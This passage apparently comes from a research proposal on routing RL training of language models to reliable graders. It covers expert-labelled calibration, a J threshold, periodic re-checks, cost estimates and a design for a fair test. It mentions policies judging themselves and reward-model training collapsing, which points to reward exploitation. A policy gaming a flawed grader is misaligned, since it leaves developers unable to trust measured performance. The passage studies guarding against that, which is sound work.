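1. Group the prompts by task. If the truth about an answer will take months to arrive, replay past questions or leave the task out.
2. Have two experts label answers from the current policy until there are 100 right and 100 wrong. If they agree little better than chance, treat the task as a matter of taste, train a preference model on the intended readers' choices and keep the run short.
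3. Measure each available grader's J on the labelled answers and drop any grader below 0.4. Also drop any grader with high exposure to a known flaw, and never let a policy be its own only judge.
4. Use the cheapest grader left. If it is a rule that often gives a whole group the same verdict, add learned scores within the verdicts, as HERO does.
5. Label a fresh sample every 100 steps and change the route if J has fallen sharply.

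For the maths graders that Tao and colleagues tested, this procedure would reject the strict rule and the Math-Verify library and choose the rule with a J of 0.68. If no rule had been good enough, it could have accepted the reward model with a J of 0.51, even though training on a reward model alone collapsed within 100 steps. The repeated check in step 5 is therefore essential, and it should probably come sooner for a reward model.

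The labelling is practical for most tasks. At 15 minutes an answer, two physicians would need a combined 100 hours to each label 200 answers about drugs, while one physician would need 19,200 hours to grade all 76,800 answers in a run.

A fair test would fix the thresholds in advance and cover at least a dozen tasks, including some with low expert agreement and some with slow outcomes. For each task, researchers would train the same policy on the same prompts once with each available grader. They would then compare the grader this rule picks with the one a dataset label would pick, a single inexpensive LLM judge used for every task, and the grader that turned out best. Experts who took no part in the routing would score the results without knowing which grader was used to train each policy, and the rule's cost would include the labelling.

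The proposal would fail if it did no better than dataset labels at the same total cost. With three repeats of each run, the first three conditions alone would take 108 training runs. Plesner and colleagues used more than 11,000 GPU-hours on three domains, so the full test would probably need a large laboratory or several groups sharing the work.
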